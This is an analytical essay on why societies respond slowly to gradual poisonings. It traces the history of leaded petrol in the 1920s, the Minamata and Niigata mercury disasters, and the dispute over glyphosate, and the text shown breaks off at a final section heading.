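# Why societies act on sudden poisonings and are slow to act on gradual ones: leaded petrol, mercury and glyphosate

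## Acute harm, chronic harm and the claim about slow response

Industrial societies have exposed whole populations to small daily amounts of toxic substances, and have often carried on for decades after competent scientists objected. Tetraethyl lead (TEL), which refiners added to petrol from 1923 to stop engine knock, put lead dust into city air for most of the twentieth century. Mercury from factories and coal smoke reaches water, where bacteria turn some of it into methylmercury, the organic form that accumulates in fish and damages the nervous systems of people who eat them. Glyphosate, the active ingredient in the weedkiller Roundup, is used on farms across the world. There is no longer serious doubt that lead and methylmercury do harm at low doses. Scientific agencies still disagree about whether glyphosate causes cancer, so its continued use may or may not be an example of slow response.

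A common explanation for governments' slow response to some poisonings is that the harm was gradual. On this account, governments act when a gas leak kills people in one night, but delay when a fuel additive lowers the IQ of each child in a city by a few points. The explanation is plausible, but people who offer it usually combine several claims that each need separate evidence.

### The terms

Acute harm is injury that appears within hours or days of a large exposure, as when a faulty boiler fills a bedroom with carbon monoxide and kills the person sleeping there by morning. Chronic harm is injury that builds up through small exposures over months or years. For example, a toddler swallows a little dust from old lead paint every day and never looks ill, but at eight she reads less well than she would have without the lead.

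Toxicologists often distinguish acute from chronic by the length of exposure instead. The *Glossary* of the US Agency for Toxic Substances and Disease Registry (ATSDR) defines an acute exposure as one lasting up to 14 days and a chronic exposure as one lasting a year or more, with "intermediate" in between. By that standard, the best-known mercury disaster was not acute. A factory discharged mercury into the bay at Minamata, Japan, and people there ate contaminated fish for much longer than 14 days. Yet in *The Global Chemical Experiment*, the environmental scientists Elsie Sunderland and Charlotte Wagner call Minamata disease an acute form of mercury poisoning, and this usage is common. Presumably it reflects how severe the illness was and how many cases occurred in one place. In this debate, "sudden" often describes harm that is severe and concentrated, even if it developed slowly.

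Latency is the time between exposure and the appearance of its effect. Asbestos is the standard example. In *Late lessons from early warnings*, Harremoës, Gee and colleagues (2001) expected asbestos dust to kill many thousands of Europeans over the following fifty years through mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen. A ban cannot help those who have already breathed in the dust. A single large exposure can also have a delayed effect, as when one heavy dose of radiation causes a cancer decades later.

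A threshold is a dose below which a substance does no harm. Two paracetamol tablets ease a headache but a bottle can destroy the liver, so the threshold lies somewhere in between. Lead may have no threshold. Doctors measure recent exposure to lead in micrograms per decilitre of blood (µg/dL). *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* (Needleman and Gee, 2013) recounts how US health authorities counted 60 µg/dL as an elevated level in a child in the 1960s, then lowered the figure in steps to 10 by the early 1990s. It also cites a pooled analysis of seven groups of children, in which a rise from below 1 to 10 µg/dL was associated with a loss of about six IQ points, and a further rise from 10 to 20 with a considerably smaller loss. If that is right, the first few micrograms do the most damage, and a regulator who waits for visible symptoms will miss most of it.

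Hazard is the capacity of a substance to do harm, and risk is the chance of harm at the exposures people actually have. Bleach is as hazardous on a locked shelf as on a nursery floor, but the risk is much greater on the floor. Part of the disagreement over glyphosate arises because some agencies assess hazard and others assess risk.

Chronic harm is easy to confuse with diffuse harm, which is spread so thinly over many people that few or no victims can be singled out. Mesothelioma is slow but hardly diffuse, since the disease is rare and asbestos causes most of it, so a doctor can usually identify both the victim and the cause. The loss of an IQ point to lead is both slow and diffuse, because nothing in an individual child distinguishes the effect of lead from the effects of poverty, schooling or luck.

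### Who has made the argument

The fullest historical case comes from the European Environment Agency, the EU body in Copenhagen that supplies environmental information to policymakers. David Gee, who worked there, started the project. Poul Harremoës, a Danish professor of environmental engineering, chaired the editors of the first volume, which appeared in 2001 with 14 case studies on subjects from X-rays to mad cow disease. The project began partly for political reasons. The EU's treaty now included the precautionary principle, the view that serious suspected harm can justify restriction before proof is complete, and Europeans and Americans were arguing about what it meant for trade. The editors wanted a record of what had happened after early warnings.

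In the European Environment Agency's collection of case studies, the editors asked each contributor when the first credible warning appeared, what the authorities then did or failed to do, what the costs and benefits were, and what lessons followed. Contributors had the most trouble with costs and benefits. *Twelve late lessons*, the chapter that draws the cases together, reports that the gap between warning and effective action was often years or decades, and in some cases more than a century.

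The European Environment Agency's second volume, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), added leaded petrol and mercury, and also looked into false alarms, which the first volume had neglected. It acknowledges that most of the cases in both volumes are "false negatives", where a warning existed and nobody took preventive action. Cases picked in this way cannot show how often societies ignore warnings. The volumes also don't compare each slow hazard with a similar sudden one, so they show that responses to gradual harm were slow, but not that they were slower than responses to sudden harm. The contributors were not neutral either, because the agency sought out people with substantial involvement in their subjects. Herbert Needleman, who co-wrote the chapter on leaded petrol, knew the history extremely well, but he was also a party to it. He had done some of the most important research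 on lead and IQ, and the industry had attacked him for it.

Harremoës and colleagues attribute the delays partly to who bears the costs and when. The costs of prevention fall now, on somebody identifiable, while the costs of doing nothing come later and fall on people who are harder to identify. They add that a lack of political will seems to have mattered even more than a lack of trusted information. A government can therefore recognise a slow harm and still decline to pay for stopping it.

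Many people now use the phrase "slow violence", which comes from *Slow Violence and the Environmentalism of the Poor* (2011) by Rob Nixon, a professor of English. He defines it as "a violence that occurs gradually and out of sight", with destruction that is delayed and scattered across time and space. He argues that people ordinarily picture violence as an explosive event, so they give toxic build-up less attention than falling bodies or burning towers. Politicians also have a reason to wait, because the benefits of preventing a slow disaster tend to come after they leave office.

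Nixon's work is interpretive, and he does not measure how attention differs between sudden and slow disasters of equal size. His examples also extend well beyond chemicals, to climate change, deforestation and the debris of wars. The word "violence" presupposes an injury, which is fair for lead and methylmercury, but using it for glyphosate would assume the harm that is in dispute. The victims he describes are mainly poor people, whose illnesses often go undiagnosed and uncounted. Some of the neglect may therefore result from who the victims are and have little to do with how slowly they fall ill.

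### Three claims that need separate tests

The weakest version of the claim is that societies *notice* sudden harm sooner, measured from first exposure to first credible warning. It would count against the claim if scientists regularly spotted chronic harms as early as acute ones. The first *Late lessons* volume mostly supports the claim. Acute effects came to light before chronic ones, sometimes by many decades, for sulphur dioxide, radiation, benzene, asbestos, the industrial chemicals PCBs and the ship paint ingredient TBT. But the European Environment Agency warns against treating this as a rule, because mad cow disease and ozone-depleting chemicals gave no acute signal first.

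Leaded petrol also fits the claim badly. In 1922 William Mansfield Clark, a chemistry professor, wrote to the US Public Health Service to warn that lead dust would hang low over busy streets. Later that year the Surgeon General, the head of the service, wrote to the chairman of General Motors that lead poisoning was cumulative and often came from minute daily quantities. Both men were predicting harm and had not yet observed it. Still, officials had the right idea about the chronic danger before the acute poisonings that killed TEL workers in 1924, so ignorance cannot be the whole reason for what followed.

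A stronger version is that societies *act* sooner on sudden harm than on gradual harm once they know of it. The delay should be measured from the warning, because measuring from first exposure would count slow detection a second time. Mass poisonings that led to years of inaction would be evidence against this version, and so would slow harms that governments restricted within a few years of a good study. The cases compared should also have roughly equally strong evidence. A regulator who acts after a dozen deaths in one factory but hesitates over a weak correlation in a survey may be responding to the quality of the evidence, which might be a mistake but would not be a bias against acting on slow harm.

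The most ambitious version of the claim is that societies act more strongly on sudden harm than on gradual harm with the same number of victims. Equal effort per victim, in money spent or restrictions imposed, would refute it. This version is much the hardest to test, because the number of chronic victims is nearly always an estimate, and usually a late one. The 1984 gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, illustrates the problem. Sunderland and Wagner put deaths from acute symptoms at more than 2,000, and cite an estimate of 15,000 to 20,000 premature deaths over the next two decades. On those figures, the later deaths outnumbered the acute ones several times over. To compare the responses, a researcher would first have to defend the larger number, and then decide which of the later measures were a response to the first night.

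Sunderland and Wagner also describe a sequence, taken from a 2006 review by the physicians Philippe Grandjean and Philip Landrigan, that complicates all three versions. An acute poisoning raises public interest and leads to funding for research on a few substances. Decades later, that research shows that much lower doses also do damage. Lead and mercury are their best examples. Bruce Lanphear, who has studied lead for more than thirty years, makes a similar point from experience. He says slow poisons rarely get attention and concedes that a crisis often helps. If they are right, slow poisons are often investigated because of a disaster, so sudden and slow harm do not simply compete for attention. A substance that does widespread chronic damage but never causes a disaster would be at the greatest disadvantage.

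### Measuring the delay

Regulatory delay is the number of years from the first credible published warning to a binding limit, and to the end of use. For leaded petrol, the result varies widely depending on the dates chosen.

Clark's 1922 letter was private, so the better starting point is May 1925, when the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson told a government conference that poisoning from leaded petrol would develop too gradually for the public to notice until the fuel was nearly universal. The US rule came 48 years later, in 1973, and leaded petrol for American cars ended 70 years later, in 1995. Needleman and Gee put the delay at 50 to 70 years. If a credible warning had to rest on measurements of the general population's exposure, the obvious candidate is the 1965 paper in which the geochemist Clair Patterson showed that ordinary people carried far more lead than their ancestors had,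 and the delay before the rule was only eight years. If it had to rest on evidence of injury in children with everyday exposures, the rule came six years before the warning, because Needleman and his colleagues published that evidence in 1979.

The length of the delay depends just as much on the end point chosen. In 1926 the Public Health Service recommended a maximum of 3 cubic centimetres of TEL per gallon and the manufacturer agreed. If voluntary limits count, the delay was about a year. New York had already banned sales after the 1924 deaths, but that ban did not last. West Germany's 1972 limit was the first in Europe, although the Oxford Lead Symposium names Japan as the first country to regulate against TEL. A limit may also have little to do with the warning that came before it. American carmakers, for example, wanted unleaded fuel in the 1970s partly because lead ruined their new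 catalytic converters.

The measure still has some use. A warning should concern the use in question, so ancient writers' knowledge that lead was poisonous should not count. A limit should be binding and lasting. The table follows these two rules as far as the histories allow.

| | Leaded petrol | Mercury | Glyphosate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wide use** | From about 1930 in the US | Since antiquity; heavy industrial releases in the twentieth century | On sale from 1974; much heavier use from 1996, with crops bred to tolerate it |
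| **First credible warning** | 1922 in private; 1925 in public | 1940, doctors' report on factory workers poisoned by methylmercury; 1959, organic mercury identified as the cause at Minamata | *Disputed:* 1985, when US regulators rated it a possible carcinogen (they reversed this in 1991); or 2015, when the World Health Organization's cancer agency rated it a probable one; or none |
| **First acute disaster** | 1924, deaths of TEL workers | 1956, official discovery of Minamata disease (severe, but not acute in the strict sense) | No mass poisoning; individual deaths after swallowing the concentrate |
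| **First binding limit on public exposure** | 1972 in West Germany; 1973 in the US | Around 1970, national limits on mercury in fish | 1970s, limits on residues in food; *disputed* whether they are strict enough |
| **Present status** | Gone from road fuel worldwide since 2021; still in some aircraft fuel | Treaty controls in force since 2017; emissions continue | In wide use; EU approval renewed in 2023 for ten years; cancer risk *disputed* |

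Kovarik's estimates of how widely Americans used leaded petrol are inconsistent. In *ETHYL*, Kovarik (2005) puts it at 90 percent of American petrol from 1930 to 1976. In a panel he wrote for Needleman and Gee's chapter, he gives 70 percent or more for the late 1930s and attributes the 90 percent figure to the manufacturer's advertising. The difference hardly matters here, since either share means that most city dwellers were breathing the exhaust.

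A limit on mercury in fish came about thirty years after the 1940 report of poisoned factory workers and about ten years after the finding at Minamata. Minamata seems the fairer starting point for measuring the delay, because the workers in the 1940 report had handled the compound at work.

There is no agreed date from which to measure a delay in acting on glyphosate. Limits usually follow warnings, but regulators set glyphosate's residue limits when they approved it as a pesticide, before any of the cancer warnings. If the agencies that find no cancer risk at ordinary exposures are correct, there is no delay to measure. If the World Health Organization's cancer agency was right in 2015, and the risk is real at the exposures people have, the delay is at least eleven years.

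## Leaded petrol, 1921 to 1926: the worker deaths and the approval of public exposure

Leaded petrol in the United States is a clear example of governments acting on sudden harm but not on gradual harm. In 1922 scientists warned about lead dust in the streets, but their warnings led only to an exchange of letters. In October 1924 five men at a New Jersey refinery died of lead poisoning within days of one another, and cities and states began to ban the fuel. By early 1926 an official committee had cleared it for general sale.

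### Engine knock and the choice of lead

A petrol engine compresses a mixture of fuel and air in a cylinder and lights it with a spark. Higher compression gets more work out of each gallon, but with the ordinary petrol of 1920 it made the mixture burn so violently that the engine hammered, which drivers called knock. Charles Kettering, the head of research at General Motors (GM), explained the problem at a government conference, recorded verbatim in the US Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925). He said that cars were getting about 5 percent of the energy out of petrol and that engines with higher compression could improve on that by at least half.

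Kettering's laboratory in Dayton, Ohio, spent years looking for an additive that would stop engine knock. Iodine worked at 3 percent of the fuel and aniline, an industrial chemical, at 2 percent, but nobody could supply enough of either. On 9 December 1921 a team under the engineer Thomas Midgley tried tetraethyl lead (TEL), which worked at one part in 1,300. The lead fouled the spark plugs, so the fuel was practical only once the team added a bromine compound that carried the lead out of the engine with the exhaust.

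Midgley already knew of an alternative to lead. In 1920 he had patented an anti-knock blend of petrol and ethanol (ordinary alcohol), according to Kovarik's *Timeline*. In October 1921 he drove a high-compression car from Dayton to an engineers' meeting in Indianapolis on petrol containing 30 percent alcohol. According to Needleman and Gee's chapter, he told the meeting that alcohol burned cleanly and didn't knock, and that American farm waste could supply enough of it to run the country's cars. But it cost two dollars a gallon. By April 1925, when the company had invested in lead, he was telling chemists that TEL was the only material known to science that would prevent knock.

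That was false, and Kovarik shows that GM and its partners knew it. They often discussed alternatives in internal memos, and Standard Oil of New Jersey was itself selling a benzene blend around Baltimore and Washington. A Commerce Department report of May 1925 listed two dozen industrial countries that routinely used alcohol blends.

It's less clear that alcohol could have replaced lead at a similar price. A penny's worth of TEL treated a gallon, whereas alcohol had to make up 10 to 20 percent of the fuel. Kettering expected Americans to burn 12 billion gallons of petrol in 1925, so treating all of it would have taken 1.2 to 2.4 billion gallons of alcohol a year. Cost estimates varied widely, and the Ford Motor Company reported only 10 to 20 cents a gallon. GM had a financial reason not to find out which estimate was right, because Midgley had calculated in 1923 that lead could earn 3 cents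 a gallon on a fifth of the market, or about $36 million a year.

### From the first warnings to the first sale

In his letter of October 1922 predicting lead dust over busy streets, William Mansfield Clark also mentioned that several people had already suffered serious lead poisoning while making TEL. The historians David Rosner and Gerald Markowitz described how the Public Health Service handled the letter in *A 'Gift of God'?* (1985). An assistant surgeon general thought the danger real and wanted experiments. The official whose division would have run them objected that they might take a year and that ordinary use of the fuel would show whether it was risky. He suggested relying on the industry for data.

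This plan was reasonable for detecting a poison that makes people collapse, but poor for detecting the effects of small doses of lead. The Surgeon General raised the cumulative danger with GM's chairman that December, and Midgley wrote the reply. He conceded that "no actual experimental data has been taken", but was confident that the average street would contain too little lead to detect. Leaded petrol went on sale in Dayton about a month later, on 1 February 1923.

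GM then paid the US Bureau of Mines to test exhaust on animals. Rosner and Markowitz found that the contract grew stricter as the work went on. By August 1924 the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, which GM and its partners had just formed to sell the additive, had the right to approve the Bureau's papers before publication. The Surgeon General later explained that his own service had no money for the research.

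### The poisonings at Dayton, Deepwater and Bayway

Pure TEL is far more dangerous than petrol containing a trace of it. It enters the body through the skin as well as the lungs, and a heavy dose attacks the brain within days. Midgley told the 1925 conference that his staff had watched for the signs of ordinary lead poisoning, which didn't appear until men were already seriously ill. Two workers died at Dayton, and about 60 had symptoms. Others died at a DuPont chemical factory in Deepwater, New Jersey, which workers called "the house of the butterflies" because poisoned men snatched at insects that didn't exist.

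Standard Oil had good reason to be careful when it opened its own TEL plant at Bayway, New Jersey, in 1924. That May, two doctors had written to the company describing the symptoms in poisoned men, including very low blood pressure and a slow pulse. According to Kovarik, DuPont engineers who visited Bayway in September thought its precautions were "grossly inadequate".

Ernest Oelgert, the first Bayway worker to die, had hallucinated that people were coming at him. He died on 26 October, and four others had died by the 30th. Rosner and Markowitz count another 35 workers with severe symptoms, out of a workforce of 49. These figures may be incomplete. Joseph Leslie, a chemical operator at Bayway, spent the next 40 years in a psychiatric hospital while most of his family believed he was dead.

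The total number of deaths at the three plants is uncertain. The Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson told the 1925 conference that counts ranged from 11 to 15. Kovarik's figures for the separate plants add up to at least 19. By any of these counts, TEL had killed and maimed workers at too high a rate to be explained by chance.

The companies still tried to blame the workers. A Bayway supervisor said the men had probably gone insane from working too hard. Midgley had earlier taken a long holiday in Florida to recover from lead poisoning, but he blamed the men for not following instructions and washed his hands in TEL in front of reporters.

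New York City, Philadelphia, New Jersey and many other places banned the sale of leaded petrol. These bans do not fit a simple claim that societies act on sudden harm and neglect gradual harm, because they restricted the diluted fuel, which had killed no drivers. The factory deaths had given officials a reason to act on the slower danger too.

However, the companies pointed out that the deaths were not evidence about exhaust. On 31 October, the day after the fifth death, the Bureau of Mines published its first results. Its researchers had exposed monkeys, dogs, rabbits, guinea pigs and pigeons to diluted exhaust 188 times over about eight months and found no lead stored in their bodies. Alice Hamilton of Harvard, a leading authority on industrial lead poisoning, objected that the cages were well ventilated and that lead dust could not build up as it would in a city. Others objected that GM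 had funded the study. Still, New York State soon relented. Henderson complained in a letter from Yale University (1925) that the state's Public Health Council had virtually authorised sales on 2 February, about three months after Bayway. New York City kept its ban for more than three years.

Also that spring, Henderson predicted that the public would notice the poisoning too late. Needleman and Gee place the prediction at the Surgeon General's conference in May, but *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* (Mielke, 2018) traces it to a speech to safety engineers on 21 April, which the *New York Times* reported. The one-month difference hardly affects any measure of the delay.

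At the end of April the Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, announced a conference of the interested parties. On 5 May the Ethyl corporation suspended sales, after about 300 million gallons. Rosner and Markowitz date the suspension to the end of the conference, but it came two weeks earlier according to the Public Health Service's own reports. Some businesses in south-western Ohio went on using the fuel despite the suspension.

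### The conference of 20 May 1925

The conference met in Washington on 20 May 1925, according to the official proceedings (Needleman and Gee give 24 May). Cumming opened by admitting that no federal law allowed him to control the shipment of a substance like TEL, even if it proved harmful. States and cities had that power. Henderson replied that the lack of federal authority mattered more than leaded petrol itself. If petrol were a food, he said, the government would already have had full authority over it.

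The manufacturers spoke first. Kettering described the savings in fuel, and DuPont's manager said his company could now make TEL safely. Frank Howard of Standard Oil, speaking for the Ethyl Corporation, argued that the health experts had only one question to answer, while industry had to think about the future of oil and motor transport. He called TEL an "apparent gift of God" and asked whether the country should give it up because some animals had died in some experiments.

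The manufacturers also had some evidence from people. Robert Kehoe, a physiologist who worked for them, had examined 30 men in Dayton, most of whom had handled the fuel or used it for about two years. He found no sign of lead poisoning, but his comparison with unexposed men failed because they had lead in them too. Emery Hayhurst of the Ohio Department of Health argued that if the fuel were dangerous, 27 months of public sales should have produced some poisonings.

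Hayhurst's argument was weak for a slow poison, though it would have been strong for a sudden danger. Henderson pointed out that 999 doctors in 1,000 would probably miss a mild case of TEL poisoning from inhalation. Few people knew that Hayhurst was also a paid consultant to the Ethyl corporation. A week earlier, he had privately agreed with a colleague who said that lead did not belong in the human body, but he feared that "human progress cannot go on under such restrictions".

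Henderson based his case on the fact that lead accumulates in the body. He said many painters and printers already carried as much lead as their bodies could cope with, so a little more from the street could make them ill. He overreached when he used dust from the Bureau of Mines' test chamber, which was 10 percent lead, as a guide to the dust garages would contain, because the chamber experiment had used five times the commercial dose of the additive.

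Hamilton thought the danger to the public was more serious than the danger to workers. A company could control conditions inside a factory, she said, "but how are you going to control the whole country?" David Edsall, the dean of Harvard Medical School, said the speakers had clearly shown a hazard, and only a careful and prolonged study could justify calling the fuel safe.

The underlying disagreement was about whether leaded petrol had to be proven safe before it was sold or proven harmful before it was banned. A doctor who had treated the Bayway survivors wanted the fuel kept off the market until it was conclusively shown not to be poisonous. Henderson wrote privately that the authorities had in the past required proof that a substance had killed a number of people before prohibiting it, and he wanted its makers to prove it harmless instead. Most of the public health officials disagreed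 with him. Henry Vaughan, the president of the American Public Health Association, saw nothing in the health statistics of large cities that would justify a ban, though those statistics could show only harms that were already being counted.

Needleman and Gee call the conference a "one day trial", though Needleman was not a neutral judge, as the lead industry later attacked his research. The meeting was short. Kovarik cites a newspaper report that the organisers had planned to hear about alternatives to lead over several days and dropped the subject at the last minute. But Henderson himself asked to finish that evening, because he and his colleagues were there at their own expense and had work to do. Alternatives still came up briefly. Kettering mentioned that alcohols could prevent knock, and Henderson said his colleagues at Yale knew of anti-knock substances other than lead, but nobody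 followed this up.

### The committee and its 252 men

The conference ended by asking Cumming to appoint seven experts to report on the fuel's hazards, if possible by 1 January 1926. It endorsed the halt in sales and specified that only public money should fund the investigation, a condition that addressed the main complaint about the Bureau of Mines. Henderson had got most of what he wanted for the time being, since the fuel was largely off the market and independent scientists were about to study it.

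The committee first met on 15 June 1925 and signed its report on 17 January 1926, seven months later. The Public Health Service's *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (1926) describes how J. P. Leake, the surgeon in charge, chose his subjects. He decided he had no time to follow newly exposed people, so he looked for men who had been using leaded petrol for as long as possible, and found them around Dayton and Cincinnati. Including two comparison groups and a group of industrial lead workers, he had 252 men.

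| Group | Men | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| A | 36 | Drivers using ordinary petrol |
| B | 77 | Drivers using leaded petrol |
| C | 21 | Garage and filling-station workers handling ordinary petrol |
| D | 57 | Garage and filling-station workers handling leaded petrol |
| E | 61 | Industrial workers exposed to lead dust |

Group E, men who breathed lead dust at work, served as a check on the tests. If the tests missed lead in these men, a negative result in drivers would be uninformative. Leake's team looked for anaemia and for weakness in the wrists and fingers, both typical signs of lead poisoning. They also checked for stippling, a speckling of the red blood cells that lead can cause, and measured lead in the men's faeces and in garage dust.

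This was a better study than anything the companies had produced, and it could have detected early poisoning in mechanics. It provided much less evidence about the public, because it included no women or children and the fuel had been on sale for less than three years. The comparison groups also lived and worked in cities where other people burned leaded petrol. Any lead from exhaust in Dayton's air reached groups A and C too, so subtracting their results from those of B and D would have hidden it.

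The investigators found some stippling but no outward signs of lead poisoning. The committee concluded that there were "no good grounds for prohibiting the use of ethyl gasoline", provided that proper regulations controlled its distribution and use. Edsall, who had called in May for prolonged study, was among those who signed.

The committee also had an estimate of public exposure from one of its members, Reid Hunt of Harvard, who calculated "very tentatively" that traffic would expose people to an average of about 0.02 micrograms of lead per cubic metre of air. According to Kovarik, Hunt relied on a laboratory test by the Ethyl corporation in which 70 percent of the lead seemed to stay in the engine. That result is hard to reconcile with Kettering's account of a bromine compound that removed lead from the engine. An engine may retain lead while deposits are forming, but not indefinitely.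 When independent scientists finally measured street air in the 1960s, they found far more lead than Hunt had estimated.

The committee could not say definitely whether leaded petrol increased the lead dust in garages. It warned that conditions might become very different if use spread, and that the slight storage of lead it had observed might eventually cause poisoning, or less obvious chronic disease, in susceptible people. It said that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse" and urged the Surgeon General to ask Congress for money to continue it. One member, C.-E. A. Winslow of Yale, also wanted to recommend an intensive search for less poisonous additives, but the final report did not include this.

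A second public conference adopted the report unanimously on 19 January 1926. Hamilton attended, as did Grace Burnham of the Workers' Health Bureau, a pro-labour group that had campaigned against the fuel. I think it more likely that they expected the promised research to follow than that they had changed their minds, though neither had the power to make the research happen.

### Factory handling and exhaust lead

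By this time the companies had done much to prevent deaths in TEL production, bringing in automatic machinery, stronger ventilation and gas masks. After Bayway, the Ethyl corporation also withdrew some 17,000 hand pumps that filling-station attendants had used to add concentrated fluid to petrol, and had suppliers mix it in bulk instead. DuPont reported making about 1.75 million pounds of TEL after July 1924 without a serious mishap, but men died when it started a second process, and it had to shut the plant and correct the ventilation. At Dayton, Kehoe counted 18 men with symptoms among roughly 100 employed after August 1924, though none of them died.

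When leaded petrol returned to the pumps, Sparks (1926) wrote sarcastically in *Ethyl Gas*, an article for the communist *Daily Worker*, that things still looked bad for garage hands and worse for the immigrants who made TEL, but that only the car-owning public mattered. Even so, engineers knew how to reduce the danger in the factories. The concentrated liquid was in a few places, and a company could keep it off its workers' skin and out of their lungs.

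Nothing comparable existed for exhaust. The Public Health Service drafted regulations for the states to adopt, but the rules for garages dealt mainly with carbon monoxide. The voluntary maximum of 1926 limited only the lead in each gallon, so the total amount of lead could still rise as people used more petrol.

The government never carried out the follow-up research, and the Ethyl corporation paid for studies instead. Kehoe, who ran them, said in 1928 that the committee had found no evidence of "immediate danger to the public health", so it had seemed better to continue the research at the industry's expense. But the committee had asked for public research because the danger might not be immediate.

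## Mercury: from mass poisoning at Minamata to limits on low exposure

After five men died at the Bayway refinery, American cities began banning leaded petrol within weeks. In Minamata, a factory town in south-western Japan, doctors had counted 11 deaths from an unexplained nervous disease by the end of August 1956. By November, university researchers had traced it to fish from a bay into which a chemical company drained its waste. The company kept using the same process for another eleven and a half years, and no government ever ordered it to stop. Minamata therefore counts against the view that visible suffering is enough to make governments act.

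### How mercury gets into fish

Most of the mercury that people release is inorganic, such as vapour from burning coal or waste metal from mines. Bacteria in low-oxygen mud at the bottom of lakes and bays convert some of it to methylmercury by attaching a methyl group (one carbon atom and three hydrogen atoms) to the mercury.

Methylmercury passes easily from the gut into the blood and binds to proteins, so animals get rid of it slowly. Plankton absorb it from the water, small fish eat the plankton and large fish eat the small fish, each keeping much of the methylmercury from every meal. A large predator can have a concentration a million times that of the water around it. Cooking doesn't remove the methylmercury, because it is in the flesh. A person takes about 50 days to clear half of a dose, so methylmercury builds up in someone who eats contaminated fish every few days.

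At Minamata, methylmercury formed inside the Chisso company's factory, without bacteria. The company used inorganic mercury as a catalyst to make acetaldehyde, a raw material for plastics, and a side reaction produced methylmercury. Chisso later argued that nobody could explain how its inorganic mercury had become organic.

### Chisso and the fishermen, 1932 to 1957

The European Environment Agency's *Minamata disease*, a chapter by Takashi Yorifuji, Toshihide Tsuda and Masazumi Harada, gives a detailed chronology. Harada had examined patients since 1961 and firmly supported them, though much of the chapter relies on official documents and court testimony.

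Chisso began making acetaldehyde at Minamata in 1932. A change to the process in 1951 and rising output may have increased the methylmercury in its waste more than eightfold by 1959. By then the factory made 85 percent of Japan's octanol, a plastics ingredient that the country had previously imported. It also paid half the town's taxes, and the engineer who had developed the acetaldehyde process was mayor for most of the 1950s.

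Animals fell ill before people did. From about 1953 local cats staggered, convulsed and ran in circles, and by August 1954 one village was complaining about mice because its cats had died. The fishing cooperative's catch fell from an average of 459 tonnes a year in 1950–53 to 96 tonnes in 1956.

On 21 April 1956 a doctor at Chisso's hospital examined a five-year-old girl who was slurring her words and could hardly walk. Her two-year-old sister soon had the same symptoms. The doctor notified the public health centre on 1 May, the date of the disease's official discovery. Doctors at first suspected an infection and put patients in an isolation ward, which made their neighbours shun them. In November a team from Kumamoto University reported that the disease was not contagious and came from fish contaminated by a heavy metal, probably from the waste of Chisso's factory.

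Officials could have acted on this under Japan's Food Sanitation Act, which allowed a prefecture to ban the sale of poisonous food. Shizuoka Prefecture had used it in 1950 against shellfish containing an unidentified toxin. Instead of imposing a ban, Kumamoto Prefecture asked the national health ministry for its opinion. The ministry replied in September 1957 that there was no clear evidence that *all* the fish and shellfish in the area were poisonous, so the Act could not apply. It recommended that the prefecture keep warning people not to eat them, but poor fishermen had no other way to make a living.

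One of the health officials behind this advice had gone beyond the law to import vaccine from Russia during a polio outbreak. When a lawyer later asked him why he had been so much more cautious at Minamata, he replied, "Chisso never existed behind the polio outbreak".

### Cat 400 and the sympathy money

In September 1958 Chisso moved its acetaldehyde drain from the bay to the Minamata River. Hajime Hosokawa, director of the company hospital, objected that any new patients near the river would prove the waste was the cause. From 1959 doctors did find patients in other villages along the coast.

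Kumamoto University's researchers concluded in July 1959 that the poison was mercury, but they suspected the wrong part of the factory. Chisso had named only one relevant product, vinyl chloride, when they asked what it made, and they couldn't show how making vinyl chloride would produce organic mercury. Chisso attacked this gap in their argument, although one of its own researchers had shown in 1951 that making acetaldehyde produced organic mercury.

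Hosokawa had meanwhile been giving a cat, number 400, waste water from the acetaldehyde process every day for 78 days. On 7 October 1959 he found that it had Minamata disease. This connected the disease to a particular waste stream, which the university team had been unable to do, although one cat is weak evidence. Chisso kept the result secret and stopped the experiments. It let him resume in 1960, and more cats fell ill, but he resigned in 1962 without having published. He testified from a hospital bed in 1970, a few months before he died.

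In November 1959 a health ministry committee named organic mercury as the cause but did not mention the factory, because a ministry official had told the committee's representative that the link was not "scientifically" proved. The trade ministry asked why nobody had fallen ill near similar factories, which was a reasonable question at the time. Researchers later answered that Chisso made more acetaldehyde than anyone else, that its process produced more methylmercury per tonne, and that salt in its water helped the methylmercury escape. But the government could have stopped people eating the fish while it waited for the answer.

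In 1959, Chisso took two measures that made the problem look solved. It installed a water treatment system that did not remove methylmercury, and it offered patients "sympathy money" of 300,000 yen for a death (about €2,900 today), 100,000 yen a year for a sick adult and 30,000 yen for a child. In return, patients gave up any further claim, even if Chisso turned out to be responsible. A court annulled these contracts in 1973.

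Milder cases received even less attention. In 1960 the prefecture measured mercury in the hair of 1,645 apparently healthy fishermen from around the Shiranui Sea, the wider body of water outside the bay. The median was 30 parts per million (ppm) in Minamata and 21.5 ppm in a community across the water, compared with 2.1 ppm in Kumamoto city. Nobody told the fishermen their results or followed up their health. A separate university survey found 131 people with signs resembling Minamata disease, but the screening council accepted only two of them. The university researchers wrote in 1962 that the disease seemed to have ended.

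### Niigata and the admission of 1968

A second outbreak undermined the argument about other factories. In January 1965 a professor in Niigata, on the opposite coast of Japan, found signs of organic mercury poisoning in a man whose hair contained 390 ppm of mercury. Showa Denko, Japan's second-largest acetaldehyde producer, had been draining waste into the Agano River upstream.

The court judgment *水俣病認定申請棄却処分取消等請求事件* (Courts of Japan, 2026), in a case brought by Niigata residents, records that doctors announced seven cases on 12 June 1965. Within days, the university and the prefecture were sending staff from house to house, and by the end of the month the prefecture had asked fishing cooperatives to stop catching fish in the lower river. Officials had never organised anything comparable at Minamata.

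Experience probably explains some of the difference, since the symptoms of mercury poisoning were now well known. Acting on fish was also cheaper at Niigata because the factory had stopped making acetaldehyde that January. Assigning blame was as slow as before. Showa Denko said that pesticide from a flooded warehouse had drifted up the river. When a government research group blamed the factory in March 1966, the trade ministry objected, and the group had to issue a weaker interim report.

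On 26 September 1968 the government finally accepted that waste from the two factories had caused the disease. Chisso had stopped making acetaldehyde four months earlier because it no longer needed to.

The usual figure of twelve years, from 1956 to 1968, therefore makes the government look better than it should, because it measures the time to an admission, and the discharge ended for commercial reasons. The poisoning was severe, concentrated in a few villages and obvious to anyone who visited, so neither slow detection nor a lack of visible victims can explain the delay. The disease was not acute in the strict sense, but by 1957 officials knew enough to ban the fish. The comparisons with polio, Shizuoka and Niigata suggest that officials moved faster when action did not threaten a powerful company.

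### Who counts as a victim

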